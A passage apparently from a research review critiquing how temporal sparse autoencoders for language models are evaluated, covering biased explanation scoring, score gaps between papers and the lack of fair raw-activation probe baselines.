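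An explanation that matches all four active passages but rejects only two of the four inactive ones scores 0.67.

This version has the opposite bias. The model that writes the explanations is instructed to describe a topic, style or purpose and not to look for a trigger token, which steers it away from the obvious explanation for a latent that fires on "U.S. Pat. No." Chunk-level SAEs did better than token-level ones on this test, but that may be partly because of how the test defines a good explanation.

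Interpretability scores also vary a lot between papers. Bhalla and colleagues give the BatchTopK SAE for Pythia-160M a score of 0.85, and Luo and colleagues, using a different judge model and procedure, give theirs 0.91. That gap is larger than many of the differences between methods. Luo and colleagues also compare their Persistent SAE with Temporal Feature Analysis on Gemma-2-2B, and report 0.89 against 0.78. The 0.89 is the best of the Persistent SAE's three scores (for all latents, slow latents and fast latents), while Temporal Feature Analysis has only one available score. The Persistent SAE's score for all latents is 0.85, which is still higher than 0.78.

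TempBench avoids some of these problems by testing several methods on the same tasks.

### Probes on the raw activations

If researchers can already label a concept, they can detect it without an SAE by training a probe on the language model's activations. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on ordinary SAE codes had no consistent advantage over these standard probes. The papers on temporal methods don't establish that probes on their codes do better.

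Bhalla and colleagues plot the accuracy of probes on raw activations, but they describe an improvement only over other SAEs. Wang and colleagues plot a raw-activation baseline for finding passages from the same document. They also test sorting scientific papers into fields, and a probe on Cross-Chunk's codes correctly classified 82.9% of papers from later years, but they discuss only how this compares with other SAEs. Luo and colleagues find that the slow latents' states form clearer subject clusters than raw activations do in a two-dimensional map. Their subject-probing scores cover only SAEs. They included raw activations in the prompt-injection test, but they don't say how the probe on raw activations performed when they discuss the results.

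The fair baseline for a T-SAE is a probe that uses the whole activation. Limiting a probe to five of the 2,304 numbers in a Gemma-2-2B activation tests individual neurons, which researchers already know are hard to interpret. A T-SAE is unlikely to beat the full probe outright, because it computes its code from a single activation, and the code can't contain any information about the subject that the activation lacks. It could still make the subject easier to learn from a few labelled examples.

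Persistent SAEs, Temporal Feature Analysis and the chunk-level methods combine information from several tokens, so they could beat a probe on a single token's activation just by using more of the text. A better baseline for them would be a probe on the average of the raw activations over the same tokens. If a Persistent SAE's state did no better than a running average of the activations, its advantage in tracking subjects would come from the averaging rather than from its learned latents.

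Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may offer no advantage over supervised methods such as probes when researchers already know which harm to look for. They consider SAEs more useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to label, such as the difference in reply length in their preference data.
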